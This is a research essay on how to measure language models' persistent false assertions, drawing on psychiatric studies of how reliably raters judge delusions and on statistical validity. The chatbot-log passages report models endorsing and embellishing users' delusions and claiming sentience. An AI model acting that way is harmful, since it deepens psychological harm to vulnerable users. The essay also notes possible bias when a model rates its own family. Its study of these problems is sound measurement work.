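Psychiatrists agree fairly well on whether a patient has a delusion, even though no definition fits every case. Bell, Halligan and Ellis (2006), in *Diagnosing delusions*, reviewed the published studies and found a mean kappa of 0.69. Agreement depended heavily on the criteria. A 1982 study compared several diagnostic systems and found agreement ranging from 0.28 for "widespread delusions" in one system to 0.81 for delusions in another.

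Structured interviews, in which the clinician asks set questions, produced acceptable agreement between raters, and standard rating scales generally produced more. Other features of the studies may explain some of this agreement. One of the highest figures for structured interviews, 0.88, came from raters who had completed a careful training programme and all watched the same videotapes. In a World Health Organization study, the clinicians may have discussed patients before making a diagnosis.

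Raters who use the same structured interview may also agree with one another more than with ordinary clinicians. Rocha Neto, Moreira and colleagues (2023) found only fair agreement between structured and unstructured interviews in their meta-analysis of schizophrenia and bipolar disorder diagnoses, *Inter-Rater Reliability between Structured and Non-Structured Interviews Is Fair in Schizophrenia*.

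Psychiatrists have had much less success agreeing on which delusions are "bizarre". The category mattered a great deal under DSM-IV, because a single bizarre delusion could satisfy the symptom requirement for schizophrenia. *What is Bizarre in Bizarre Delusions?* (Cermolacce, Sass and Parnas, 2010) describes how the wording changed between editions of the manual. DSM-III required content that was "patently absurd", DSM-III-R asked whether the person's culture would find the idea totally implausible, and DSM-IV added that the delusion must not be understandable or derive from ordinary experience.

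Bell and colleagues calculated a mean kappa of 0.52 for bizarre delusions, which fell to 0.39 when they left out the studies with serious flaws. The differences between studies are easier to understand after looking at who did the rating:

- Flaum, Arndt and Andreasen (1991), in *The reliability of "bizarre" delusions*, asked 45 psychiatrists, from trainees to experts, to classify 40 delusional ideas. Kappa was below 0.40 whether or not they had a structured definition.
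- Twelve raters classified 180 patients' delusions for Spitzer, First and colleagues, in *The reliability of three definitions of bizarre delusions*. Two definitions gave kappas of 0.64 and 0.65, and a third gave 0.45. The raters were the researchers themselves or their associates.
- Mojtabai and Nicholson (1995), in *Interrater reliability of ratings of delusions and bizarre delusions*, adapted 30 of these descriptions and gave them to 50 randomly chosen psychiatrists. Their kappas were between 0.38 and 0.43.
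- Two further studies reported kappas of 0.78 and of 0.85 to 0.92. In the first, raters had discussed their ratings every week for a year and a half. In the second, they practised together and made some ratings jointly.

The comparison between the second and third studies is the most useful because they used similar material but different kinds of raters. People who work together seem to develop a shared sense of what is bizarre that an outsider with the same written definition lacks. Bell and colleagues therefore recommend using randomly selected raters who work independently, and ask researchers to report any training or discussion.

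### Ratings of chatbot messages

The closest evidence on language models comes from studies of chatbots that encourage users' delusions. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm. They wrote 28 codes, such as one for the chatbot claiming to be sentient, and had Gemini 3 Flash apply them to the messages. To check its labels, they had three people rate each of 20 messages per code, ten that Gemini had flagged and ten drawn at random.

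| | Random messages | Flagged messages | All 560 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three people agreed | 87.9% | 59.6% | 73.8% |
| Fleiss's kappa among the people | 0.555 | 0.444 | 0.613 |
| Share of Gemini's "yes" labels that most people accepted | 38.8% | 65.6% | 61.2% |
| Cohen's kappa, Gemini against the majority | 0.448 | 0.264 | 0.566 |

The kappas are higher for the whole sample than for either half. Most random messages were negative and many flagged ones were positive, so combining them lowered the agreement expected by chance, which raised kappa without any improvement in the rating. The raters were also study authors who knew the codes well, so randomly chosen raters might agree less.

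Gemini's performance on random messages is probably the better guide to its performance on the full logs. It labelled 49 of the 280 "yes", while the human majority labelled only 25 "yes". Moore and colleagues recommend using the tool only for broad statistics or to find messages for people to check. For the two most sensitive user codes, they checked every message Gemini had flagged. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged for suicide or self-harm, but only 82 of the 133 flagged for violence. Checking flagged messages removes false alarms but cannot find messages Gemini missed.

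One of the 28 codes, whether the chatbot dismisses counterevidence, is close to what a study of persistent false assertion would need. All three people said "no" to 16 of its 20 messages, and each of the other four got one "yes". All three agreed on 80% of the messages, yet kappa was −0.071, because no two people said "yes" to the same message. At the cutoff that Moore and colleagues adopted, Gemini labelled all 20 "no", which gave it an accuracy of 100%. The sample contained no message that most of the three people accepted as an example, so this result doesn't show whether Gemini, or anyone else, can recognise the behaviour.

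In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used the same logs to study how delusions persist over a conversation. Raters judged whether a message showed apparent belief in something impossible or highly implausible, excluding jokes, fiction and figures of speech. Fleiss's kappa was 0.60 for chatbot messages and 0.53 for user messages. On chatbot messages, the automated rater had a precision of 0.75 (most people agreed with three-quarters of its "yes" labels) and a recall of 0.82 (it found 82% of the messages that most people labelled "yes"). On user messages, its precision was 0.67 and its recall was 0.80.

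These numbers match the earlier study's results for the same two codes, each based on only 20 messages. The precision of 0.75 is nine out of twelve, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.47 to 0.91. Mehta and colleagues then treated the automated labels as correct in a statistical model and found that the chatbot's earlier messages did more than the user's to sustain a delusion.

They acknowledge that the model does not account for labelling errors. Such errors could matter here, because the automated rater received three earlier messages along with each message it labelled. If a delusional message made the rater more likely to flag the next one, the chatbot would appear more persistent than it was. Its instructions were to use earlier messages only to clear up ambiguity, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

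Averaging several people's ratings helps with random errors. Česnik, Kapelj and Vidmar, in *Human Annotation and Evaluation of Confabulations in Large Language Models*, had three cognitive science students label 608 responses from Llama 3.1 8B. They were looking for confabulations, by which the study means unsupported, invented or misleading information presented as fact. The students labelled 59% of the responses this way, a high share partly because the prompts were designed to elicit confabulations. The intraclass correlation was 0.605 for a single rater and 0.821 for the average of three. The second figure follows from the first by a standard formula for the average of *k* raters, each with reliability *r*:

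*kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*] = (3 × 0.605) / (1 + 2 × 0.605) ≈ 0.82.

A researcher who quotes 0.821 should therefore have three people rate every response. If only one person rates the rest of a dataset, the relevant figure is 0.605.

Agreement also depends heavily on how a criterion is worded. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, wrote seven yes-or-no questions about how chatbots respond to users with psychosis. Two people answered all seven for 64 responses and reached a kappa of 0.80. They then discussed their disagreements and settled on a set of labels, which the researchers used to test three automated raters. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched these labels perfectly on whether the response failed to suggest professional help. A majority vote of the three automated raters had a kappa of only 0.34 on whether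 the response encouraged or embellished the delusion.

Raters can check the text for a suggestion to see a doctor, but to identify embellishment they must judge what the user already believed and what the chatbot added. Resistance to correction may likewise be easier to identify than entrenchment. Raters can usually see whether a model repeated "1880" after an objection, but it is harder to say whether it explained away the evidence.

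### Agreement and accuracy

Reliability is how much repeated ratings agree, and validity is how well they measure what they are supposed to. Ratings can be perfectly reliable without being valid. For example, if every rater marks answers as confident only when they contain the word "definitely", kappa will be 1, but the ratings may have little to do with how strongly the model favours those answers.

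Cermolacce and colleagues make a similar complaint about research on bizarre delusions. In their view, psychiatrists pursued reliability by looking only at the content of the delusion, and neglected how the patient experienced it and what bizarreness is. An easier question might have improved agreement, but it would have measured something else. Research on language models runs the same risk, because it is easier to score whether a model repeated the same sentence than whether it kept the claim.

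Moore and colleagues reviewed some disagreements and found cases where the human majority was probably mistaken. In one message, the chatbot said it could feel the user's feet on the earth. Two of the three raters said this did not misrepresent its abilities, but the researchers thought it probably did. In another case, only Gemini labelled a reply as a summary of the user's question, and the researchers thought that label might be right. A low kappa between an automated rater and the human majority therefore partly reflects the human raters' mistakes.

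Raters may also agree about something that changes by the next day. *Delusion progression process from the perspective of patients with psychoses* reports a reliability of 0.84 between raters for "delusional mood", but only 0.42 when the same patients were assessed again. Similarly, ten people can agree that a model kept to a false claim in one transcript even if it would drop the claim in the next conversation. To detect this, the researcher has to run the conversation again rather than add more raters.

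### When the rater is a language model

Automated raters make large studies affordable, but they can share the errors they are supposed to detect. Suppose a model keeps asserting that it is 2024 and rejects recent news as fake. An automated rater with a similar training cutoff might also classify the news as fake and rate the model's response as suitably cautious. Two automated raters that both made this mistake would agree with each other.

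A rater that shares one model's errors can rank that model above another that makes fewer. Suppose an automated rater detects half of the false assertions it would make itself and 90% of the others. Model A, a close relative of the rater, makes 40 false assertions, 30 of which the rater would also make. The rater finds 15 of those 30 and 9 of the other 10, for a total of 24. Model B makes 30 false assertions, 5 of which the rater would also make, and the rater finds 25. Model A therefore looks slightly better than model B, although it made a third more false assertions.

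Reese and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing automated raters that had not written any of the responses. They also tried a majority vote among the three raters. If three independent raters are each right 80% of the time, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time, but the gain disappears if they all make the same mistakes. The vote had a kappa of 0.74 against the agreed labels, compared with 0.75, 0.68 and 0.56 for the individual raters. It was no better than the best single rater, possibly because the raters shared errors or because the other two were weaker.

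In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) replayed parts of the real chat logs to newer models and used GPT-5.1 to score the replies. They cite a kappa of 0.566 and an accuracy of 77.9% for the scoring method, but those figures are for Gemini 3 Flash in the earlier study. An appendix compares the two automated raters on the 16 codes that *DelusionEval* uses.

| Automated rater | Cohen's kappa | Accuracy |
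|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.562 | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.509 | 79.8% |

Gemini has the higher kappa, but GPT-5.1 has the higher accuracy. This can happen when most messages in the sample are negative and one rater labels fewer messages positive, because that rater raises fewer false alarms but misses more real cases. Neither figure alone is enough reason to prefer one rater.

GPT-5.1 also rated models from its own family. GPT-5.4 endorsed delusions in 1.2% of its replies, compared with 12.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 62.3% for Grok 4.20. Some of these gaps may be due to the rater's bias towards its own family, but that bias can't have helped every GPT model much, because GPT-4o's rate was 36.7%. Rating errors are also unlikely to account for most of the gap between GPT-5.4 and Grok, because it is so large. A gap of a few percentage points would be much weaker evidence that two models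 differ.

For persistent false assertions, researchers can avoid part of the problem by giving the automated rater a reference answer, so that the rater only has to decide whether the model's statement contradicts that answer. They should also compare the rater's labels with people's labels separately for each model, because a single kappa for all models together would not show whether the rater missed more errors from models related to it.

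### How rating errors hide links between criteria

Unreliable ratings also make it harder to tell whether the criteria go together. Suppose raters score transcripts for resistance to correction and for entrenchment. Each score combines the real level of the feature with some rating error. If the errors on the two criteria are independent, they don't make the scores rise and fall together, but they do spread the scores out. This weakens the correlation:

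observed correlation = true correlation × √(*r*₁ × *r*₂),

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the reliabilities of the two scores. If the true correlation is 0.7 and each score has a reliability of 0.6, the observed correlation is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Even a perfect correlation would appear as 0.6. Averaging three raters would raise each reliability to about 0.82 and the observed correlation to about 0.57.

Differences in reliability can also create a false pattern. Suppose a computer measures two criteria with a reliability of 0.95, and raters measure two others with a reliability of 0.6. If every pair has a true correlation of 0.7, the observed correlations are as follows.

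| Pair of criteria | Observed correlation |
|---|---|
| Both measured by computer | 0.67 |
| One of each | 0.53 |
| Both scored by raters | 0.42 |

A researcher might conclude that the first two criteria belong together and the others are only loosely connected, when they differ only in how well they were measured.

Dividing the observed correlation by √(*r*₁ × *r*₂) gives an estimate of the true correlation, but it also widens the confidence interval. With 50 transcripts, a 95% confidence interval for an observed correlation of 0.42 runs from about 0.16 to 0.62. After the correction, it runs from 0.27 to slightly above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. Improving the ratings is better than relying on the correction.

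The formula also assumes that errors on different criteria are independent. If one person scores every criterion, their general impression may affect all the scores. For example, someone who has just read ten replies that repeat a false claim may judge the wording to be more confident than it is. The criteria would then seem to correlate partly because the same person rated them.

### Scoring each criterion separately

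Psychiatry has a precedent for separate scores. The Psychotic Symptom Rating Scales score features of a delusion, such as conviction and disruption to life, separately. In *French version validation of the psychotic symptom rating scales (PSYRATS)*, which included 94 patients with delusions, the intraclass correlations for these items were between 0.92 and 1.00, compared with 0.87 for a single delusion score on another scale.

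A protocol for persistent false assertions could ask separate questions and show raters only the material they need.

| Question | What the rater sees | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model present the claim as true? | The conversation up to the claim | Yes, no, unclear |
| Is the claim false? | The claim and a dated reference | True, false, undetermined |
| How much doubt does the wording express? | The claim in the model's own words | None, some, a lot |
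| How good was the objection? | The objection and any evidence, without the reply | No reason, weak reason, strong reason |
| Did the model keep the claim? | Each reply to an objection | Kept it, suspended judgement, endorsed the opposite, unclear |
| Does the claim shape other answers? | Answers to related questions from new conversations | Fits the claim, fits the truth, neither |

One rater judges the wording and another judges the objection, and neither knows how the argument ended. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) uses a similar precaution. Two raters with doctoral training in clinical psychology judged simulated users' messages for distress and delusional content without seeing the rest of the conversation, and could add a note if a message was ambiguous. But some questions need context, since a rater can't tell from the word "Alright" alone whether ChatGPT has changed its answer.

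Before the main rating, the raters should practise on transcripts that the study will not use again. Reese and colleagues did this with three of their 19 prompts and rewrote the criteria that produced poor agreement. At least three people who did not write the questions should then rate each item independently. They can discuss disagreements afterwards and agree on final labels, but the researchers should calculate reliability from the original ratings. The researchers should also publish the number of "yes" and "no" labels for each question, because kappa is hard to interpret without these counts.

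Rare cases require a large sample, but people do not have to read all of it. Suppose an automated rater flags 50 of 1,000 transcripts. People check all 50 and find 15 genuine cases, then check a random 200 of the other 950 and find two more. At that rate, the 950 unflagged transcripts contain about 9.5 cases, which brings the estimated total to 24.5. Checking only the flagged transcripts would have missed more than a third of that total.

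A separate group of raters could read the full transcripts and judge only whether each one shows a persistent false assertion. If they agree with one another but the criterion scores don't predict their answers, the list of criteria is probably missing something they noticed.

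## Whether the criteria go together

Adding up the scores for the separate criteria is useful only if the criteria are related. Otherwise, the total combines unrelated measurements and provides little information.

### Counts, weights and profiles

An entrenched claim can shape a model's related answers and bias how the model treats new evidence. Scoring these two parts of entrenchment separately, along with falsity, confidence and resistance to correction, gives five yes-or-no criteria.

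A count rule sets a minimum number of criteria. "At least four" allows 6 of the 32 possible profiles: one with all five criteria, and five that each lack a different one. Any two of these profiles share at least three criteria. "At least three" allows 16 profiles, and two of them may share only one criterion. Psychiatrists use a count rule to diagnose major depression. According to *The Network Theory of Psychiatric Disorders*, the diagnosis requires at least five of nine symptoms, so two patients with it may have just one symptom in common.

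The table gives invented scores from 0 to 1 for two false claims.

| | Wrong letter count | Wrong current year |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Resistance to correction | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Effect on related answers | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Biased treatment of evidence | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If a score of 0.5 or more counts as "yes", each claim meets three of the five criteria, and falsity is the only one they share. Counting this way also puts 0.49 and 0.51 in opposite categories, while 0.51 and 0.99 count the same.

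A weighted score keeps these differences of degree, but the researcher has to choose the weights. Doubling the weight of the two entrenchment scores ranks the wrong year above the letter count, 3.3 to 2.2. Doubling the weight of confidence instead ranks the letter count higher, 2.9 to 2.3. The researcher could justify the weights by showing how well each criterion predicts harm to users. Without such evidence, the ranking mostly reflects the researcher's priorities.

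The third option is to report the profile without combining the scores into a total. A developer can then see that the letter count needs a fix for stubbornness and that the wrong year is distorting other work. But two models may each do better on some criteria, which leaves no overall ranking. Even a profile can be too coarse, since a single entrenchment score would hide a split like the one in the inverse-cube claim.

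### Does each criterion measure one thing?

Psychologists use "construct" for a theoretical quantity, such as intelligence, that nobody can measure directly. A test has construct validity if it measures the construct it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) applies this idea to benchmarks for language models and distinguishes several aspects of it. Content validity, for example, requires the test to cover every important part of the phenomenon. A test of persistence that challenged the model only with bare disagreement, never with evidence, would lack content validity.

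Two further checks use correlations. Convergent validity means that measures of the same thing correlate, and discriminant validity means that they correlate less with measures of something else. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the example of mathematics benchmarks, whose scores should correlate if they all measure mathematical reasoning. Similarly, a score for resistance to correction should correlate more with another resistance score than with, say, the length of the model's replies. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents a sycophancy scale that its developers checked with psychological methods, but no such scale exists for persistent false assertion.

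Confidence may fail the convergent check. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) compared three measures on the same questions: stated confidence, agreement among ten sampled answers, and a probe that read the model's activations before it answered. Agreement and the probe were moderately correlated in most tests, but stated confidence had a correlation of only 0.086 with the other two.

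Different ways of asking models for their confidence didn't agree either. The researchers asked for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five verbal labels, and for a choice between answering and passing. The correlations between these formats were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, all below the minimum of 0.60 that the researchers had set in advance. In the answer-or-pass format, a correct answer earned one point and a wrong one lost two, so answering raised the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeded two-thirds. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

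*Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (2026) likewise found little or no correlation between stated confidence and token probabilities in machine translation. So even if one measure of confidence predicts resistance, another may not.

Ghosh and colleagues tested small, fairly old models with at most seven billion weights, and more capable models seem to be more consistent. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) took 500 cases from each of three subjects (kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments) and asked models for 16 different outputs about each case, including probabilities, yes-or-no decisions and bets. For the most capable models, one hidden number per case, inferred from some of the outputs, predicted the others well, ranking pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time. Adding a second hidden number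 did not detectably improve the predictions.

This is the best evidence that a single quantity can underlie many of a model's responses. But nobody argued with the models in this study, and the questions were about uncertain cases rather than false claims the models had already made.

### Three explanations for a cluster

If the criteria tend to occur together, they may have a common cause, as in Boyd's property clusters. In a language model, the cause might be a strong internal representation of the claim, learned from many documents. If so, training the model to hedge would change its wording but not its resistance or its other answers.

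The criteria may instead merely define an index, as income and education can define socio-economic status. A pay rise increases a person's score without changing their education. The criteria in an index need not correlate, and they may have no common cause whose removal would lower them all.

The criteria might also cause one another, as Borsboom (2017) proposes for psychiatric symptoms in *A network theory of mental disorders*. Someone who thinks other people can read his mind may become suspicious and avoid company, and then nobody is around to correct the idea. In a commentary on Borsboom's paper, Jones, Heeren and McNally (2017) describe the symptoms as parts of the disorder rather than effects of it. A language model could have a similar loop, in which a confident reply enters the context, the model repeats it, and each repetition makes the next confident reply more likely.

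| Explanation | Correlations in an unselected sample | Effect of lowering only the model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Yes | The other criteria stay the same |
| Index | Not necessarily | The total falls, but the other criteria stay the same |
| Mutual influence | Yes, between linked criteria | Resistance falls too, if confidence feeds it |

If the criteria share a common cause, removing it would weaken them all at once, whereas an index has no such cause to remove. If the criteria influence one another strongly enough, the pattern may persist after its original cause is gone, which Borsboom calls hysteresis. For example, a misleading document might lead a model to make a false claim, and the model might keep defending the claim after someone deletes the document. Deleting the model's own earlier replies as well would show whether they were sustaining that defense.

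*Emergence of psychopathological computations in large language models* (2025) adapts Borsboom's theory to language models, partly because the theory doesn't presuppose subjective experience or a biological body. *The Network Theory of Psychiatric Disorders* notes that the theory's supporters often justify causal links between symptoms by saying the links make sense, and that critics could question whether such intuitions are reliable. The loop of confident replies is plausible, but it is open to the same objection until someone interrupts it and measures the result.

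Correlations can't settle the matter on their own. Kruis and Maris (2016), in *Three representations of the Ising model*, proved this for yes-or-no data. Let *x*ᵢ be +1 if criterion *i* is present and −1 if it is absent, let *s* be the sum of the *x*ᵢ, and let δᵢ set how common each criterion is. In a simple model of mutual influence, the probability of a profile is proportional to

exp(Σ δᵢ*x*ᵢ + ½*s*²).

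The ½*s*² term makes profiles in which the criteria agree more likely, as if each criterion pulled the others along. But a standard identity allows us to rewrite that part:

exp(½*s*²) = (1/√(2π)) ∫ exp(*s*θ − ½θ²) dθ.

The new quantity θ works like a hidden common cause. Once θ is fixed, *s* is no longer squared, and the criteria are independent. Both descriptions give every profile the same probability, so no amount of such data can distinguish between them.

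Kruis and Maris also show that independent criteria can produce the same probabilities if researchers see only the cases that a common effect has selected. This is a practical danger here, because researchers may be tempted to study only claims that already qualify as cases. Suppose that five criteria are independent and each is present in half of all claims. Among claims that meet at least three, any two criteria have a correlation of −0.16, because a claim that lacks one criterion must meet more of the others to qualify. The sample therefore needs to include claims that don't qualify.

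### What the statistics can show

The usual starting point is a correlation matrix, a table of the correlations between every pair of criteria. It would show, for example, if confidence correlates with resistance but neither correlates with effects on other answers. It is best to make a separate matrix for each language model, because differences between models can produce a correlation when their answers are pooled. If one model expresses high confidence in every answer and rarely changes its answers when challenged, while another hedges and usually changes them, the pooled data would show a correlation between confidence and resistance even if confidence doesn't predict which answers either model keeps.

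Cronbach's alpha condenses the matrix into one number. In its standardised form, *k* criteria with an average correlation of *r* have

α = *kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*].

Alpha has the same formula as the reliability of an average of several raters, with criteria in place of raters. With five criteria, alpha is 0.36 if their average correlation is 0.1, and 0.77 if it is 0.4. Alpha also rises with the number of criteria, so twenty criteria with an average correlation of 0.1 have an alpha of 0.69.

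A high alpha doesn't show that the criteria measure a single thing. Suppose a study has three measures of confidence and three of entrenchment. Measures of the same feature correlate at 0.8, and measures of different features don't correlate. Six of the fifteen pairs correlate, so the average correlation is 0.32 and alpha is 0.74, even though the two features are unrelated. *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha* explains that consistency among items is necessary for a single dimension but not sufficient. *Cronbach's alpha in mathematics education research* quotes researchers who confused the two, taking alphas of 0.90 to 0.92 as a sign that their scale was "measuring one construct".

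Factor analysis is a method for finding a small number of hidden variables, called factors, that could produce the correlations. Each criterion has a loading on each factor, which measures how closely the criterion follows it. If there is only one factor, the correlation between two criteria is the product of their loadings, so loadings of 0.9 and 0.5 imply a correlation of 0.45. In the example with six measures, factor analysis would produce two factors of equal strength, one for confidence and one for entrenchment.

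The number of factors a study finds depends on which measures researchers include. *Dimensional Approach to Delusions* describes earlier studies that found one, two or four factors in delusions. The study that found one factor used six dimensions, most of which concerned some aspect of conviction. Similarly, a study of language models that used five measures of confidence and one of entrenchment might find one strong factor, which would reflect confidence.

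Latent class analysis tests whether cases fall into distinct groups. Suppose half of a model's claims belong to a persistent group, in which each criterion is present 90% of the time, and half to an ordinary group, in which each is present 10% of the time. If the criteria are independent within each group, any two of them have a correlation of 0.64 across the whole sample. Two distinct groups like these would support the idea of a distinct kind of error, while a smooth range of scores would suggest that persistence is a matter of degree.

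Rating error lowers all these correlations, so a weak one may partly reflect poor measurement. If every claim in the dataset is false, falsity doesn't vary, so it can't correlate with anything.

### The evidence so far

The link between confidence and resistance has the most support. Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma's initial confidence predicted whether it would change its answer, even after controlling for the type and accuracy of the advice. Xu and colleagues found that models insisted on their confident errors more often than on other errors. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), models that gave higher confidence ratings were less likely to follow a document that contradicted them. The correlation across all conditions was only −0.23, but this may understate the link because the ratings varied little. Gemini, for instance, gave the top rating on a five-point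 scale 91% of the time.

A model that is confident in an answer may still abandon it under pressure, though. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, kept only questions that GPT-4o answered with at least 95% confidence, then tried to talk six models out of their correct answers. In the basic version of the test, GPT-4o-mini's robustness score was 84% on general-knowledge questions but 43% on medical ones. Llama 3.2-3B averaged 3.5% over three subjects. The filter used GPT-4o's confidence rather than each model's own, so some models may have been unsure from the start. Sokol and colleagues also got models to abandon claims chosen for being both certain and central, including basic arithmetic.

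Experiments that change confidence are more informative than correlations, but the results so far are ambiguous. Kumaran and colleagues found that when Gemma's first answer was visible to it, its confidence rose and it changed its answer less often. Higher confidence may have caused the resistance, or the visible answer may have caused both. Huang and colleagues found that models gave way sooner when asked to state their confidence during an argument. Asking this changes the confidence a model reports, but may not change the confidence itself.

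The evidence on entrenchment comes mainly from implanted claims. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, a claim's prior plausibility predicted most measures of belief depth, as one might expect if those measures had a common cause. But claims introduced by prompting often spread to related answers without surviving a challenge.

Evidence also suggests that confident errors are of more than one kind. Kim and colleagues found that measures based on the meaning of repeated answers were best at detecting errors that a rewording could fix, while signals from inside the model were best at detecting errors that no rewording fixed.

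*On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) applies factor analysis to model behaviour. Two factors explained 78% of the variance in how agents carried out tasks, and one of them reflected how much an agent analysed its observations before acting. A separate analysis of the agents' language included a factor for how certain their reports sounded. Because the analyses were separate, they don't show whether agents that sound certain also behave differently. The factors also describe differences between models, whereas a study of persistent false assertion needs factors that describe differences between claims.

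Research on delusions suggests that conviction may be only loosely connected to the other criteria. In *Dimensional Approach to Delusions*, most pairs of dimensions had correlations between 0.15 and 0.53, but conviction did not correlate significantly with whether patients acted on their delusions. In a factor analysis, conviction, preoccupation and pervasiveness (how far the delusion spread through a patient's experience) formed one factor, and action and distress formed another. An average correlation of 0.3 would give the six dimensions a Cronbach's alpha of 0.72, which could easily be mistaken for evidence of a single dimension.

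Later studies of patients also suggest that conviction is partly separate from other features of delusions, such as preoccupation and distress. In *French version validation of the psychotic symptom rating scales (PSYRATS) for outpatients*, preoccupation had loadings of about 0.75 on the main factor, but conviction had a loading of only 0.41, so the factor accounted for about 17% of its variation. *Delusional Distress is Associated With Emotion Dysregulation in Schizophrenia-Spectrum Disorders* found that trouble managing emotions was associated with distress and preoccupation but not with conviction. *Relating latent factors of reasoning, affect, and cognition to the delusional experience* found a similar pattern for emotional problems. In that study, conviction was related only to how patients updated their beliefs, and that link narrowly missed statistical significance after correction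 for multiple tests. Conviction and distress may therefore have different causes, even in patients who have both.

For language models, no study has yet measured confidence, resistance to good evidence and effects on other answers for the same set of naturally occurring false claims. Each study covers one or two of the three pairs of these criteria, usually with different models and questions. Strong correlations for two pairs wouldn't guarantee one for the third. If confidence had a correlation of 0.6 with both resistance and effects on other answers, the correlation between those two could still be anywhere from −0.28 to 1.

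### Is it only firm commitment?

Even if the criteria correlated perfectly, they might have little to do with falsity. A model can also state a true fact confidently, such as that Paris is the capital of France, maintain it under pressure and use it in other answers. Belief depth even uses genuine knowledge as its standard. The criteria may therefore describe firm commitment in general, and a persistent false assertion may be a firm commitment that happens to be wrong.

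*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) provides the best support for this objection. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and decided whether to show it to a fictitious user or replace it with "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with an average AUROC difference of 0.16.

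This could happen even if stated confidence were only an estimate of correctness, because a model might withhold every answer below some level of confidence. Kumaran therefore studied four models that answered without step-by-step reasoning. In these models, token probabilities predicted correctness better than stated confidence did. Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted whether a model committed to an answer (median AUROC 0.64), but it predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49).

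Gemma 4's internal activations showed a similar difference. Immediately after the model answered, and before any mention of withholding answers, a probe could predict whether it would later withhold the answer with an AUROC of about 0.94. A probe for correctness reached only about 0.66. Steering the activations in a direction associated with stated confidence also changed how often the model withheld its answers. Kumaran concludes that the confidence report and the decision to withhold reflect a shared internal state, which would be a common cause of both.

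The results don't show that this state is unaffected by whether an answer is true. For every combination of model and test, the models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones, by 3 to 26 percentage points. The experiments also didn't present the models with good evidence against their answers, and keeping an answer then is harder than standing by it when nobody has objected.

The objection affects how a developer should try to fix the problem. If the same commitment protects true and false claims, weakening it will make the model drop its correct answers more easily as well as its errors. In that case, it would be better to improve how the model weighs evidence or to give it more accurate information. If false claims have some extra source of resistance, a developer might be able to remove it without harming the true ones.

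### Comparing true and false claims

A matched comparison could decide between these possibilities. Researchers would ask one model several thousand factual questions, each in many new conversations, and keep the claims it makes nearly every time. They would check these claims against a dated reference and pair each false claim with a true one that has the same kind of answer and is similar in subject, obscurity and confidence. For example, a wrong opening year for one Scottish bridge might be paired with the right opening year for another.

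Confidence needs two separate sets of measurements, one for choosing the pairs and one for the analysis. Otherwise, some false claims will get into the sample because random variation made their confidence look unusually high, and they will seem easier to correct than true claims with the same score.

The researchers would then measure the other criteria for both members of each pair, using new conversations for each test:

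- They dispute the claim without giving a reason.
- They present a document that contradicts it, with an altered date if the claim is true.
- They ask questions whose answers depend on the claim.
- They show the model a further piece of evidence, such as a photograph of a plaque, and ask what it means.

Suppose the model keeps 30% of its true claims after reading a document that contradicts them. The percentage it keeps of false claims with the same initial confidence would distinguish three possibilities.

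| False claims kept | Most likely interpretation |
|---|---|
| 30% | Firm commitment in general, regardless of truth |
| 55% | An extra source of resistance in false claims |
| 15% | Other knowledge helps the model recognise its errors |

The researchers should also calculate separate correlation matrices for the true and false claims. The criteria might have the same average levels in both groups but correlate differently. For example, confidence might correlate with wide effects on other answers for true claims, which many documents support in many ways, but not for false claims that the model learned as isolated sentences. If a cluster of criteria appeared only among the false claims, that would be good evidence that persistent false assertion is more than commitment plus error.

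Comparing correlations among false and true claims would take many questions. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between a correlation of 0.4 among false claims and 0.6 among true claims requires about 220 claims of each kind. A model that is wrong 5% of the time would have to answer at least 4,400 questions to produce 220 errors, and more if some errors don't recur or have no good match among the true claims. Harder questions would produce errors faster, but equally obscure true claims would be harder to find.

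Researchers could run a more controlled version by training a model on documents about real but obscure facts it doesn't know. They would write documents about each fact, as Slocum and colleagues did for their implanted claims, and toss a coin for each fact to decide whether its documents give the true version or an altered one. The true and false claims would then have the same number of supporting documents in the same style, which matching can't fully guarantee for errors that arise on their own.

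Even here, the choice of facts would affect the result. Nothing else the model has learned is likely to conflict with an altered number of steps in a remote lighthouse, so the model should treat the true and altered numbers alike. The opening year of a railway bridge is connected to more facts the model may have learned, such as the dates of the first trains across it and the career of its engineer. If false claims differ from true ones in how they resist correction or affect other answers, the difference should be larger for facts like the bridge's opening year.

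## Whether a system without stable beliefs can hold a false one

When a model states a falsehood confidently and defends it, it is natural to say that the model has a false belief. A short argument concludes that it can't have one:

1. A false belief is a belief.
2. A belief has to be fairly stable across contexts.
3. Language models have no states that are stable enough.
4. Therefore, language models have no false beliefs.

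Some evidence supports the third premise. Sokol and colleagues got every model they tested to abandon at least one very basic claim within 20 turns. If the argument is sound, "Gemini thinks it is 2024" is only a figure of speech.

### Measuring assertions without beliefs

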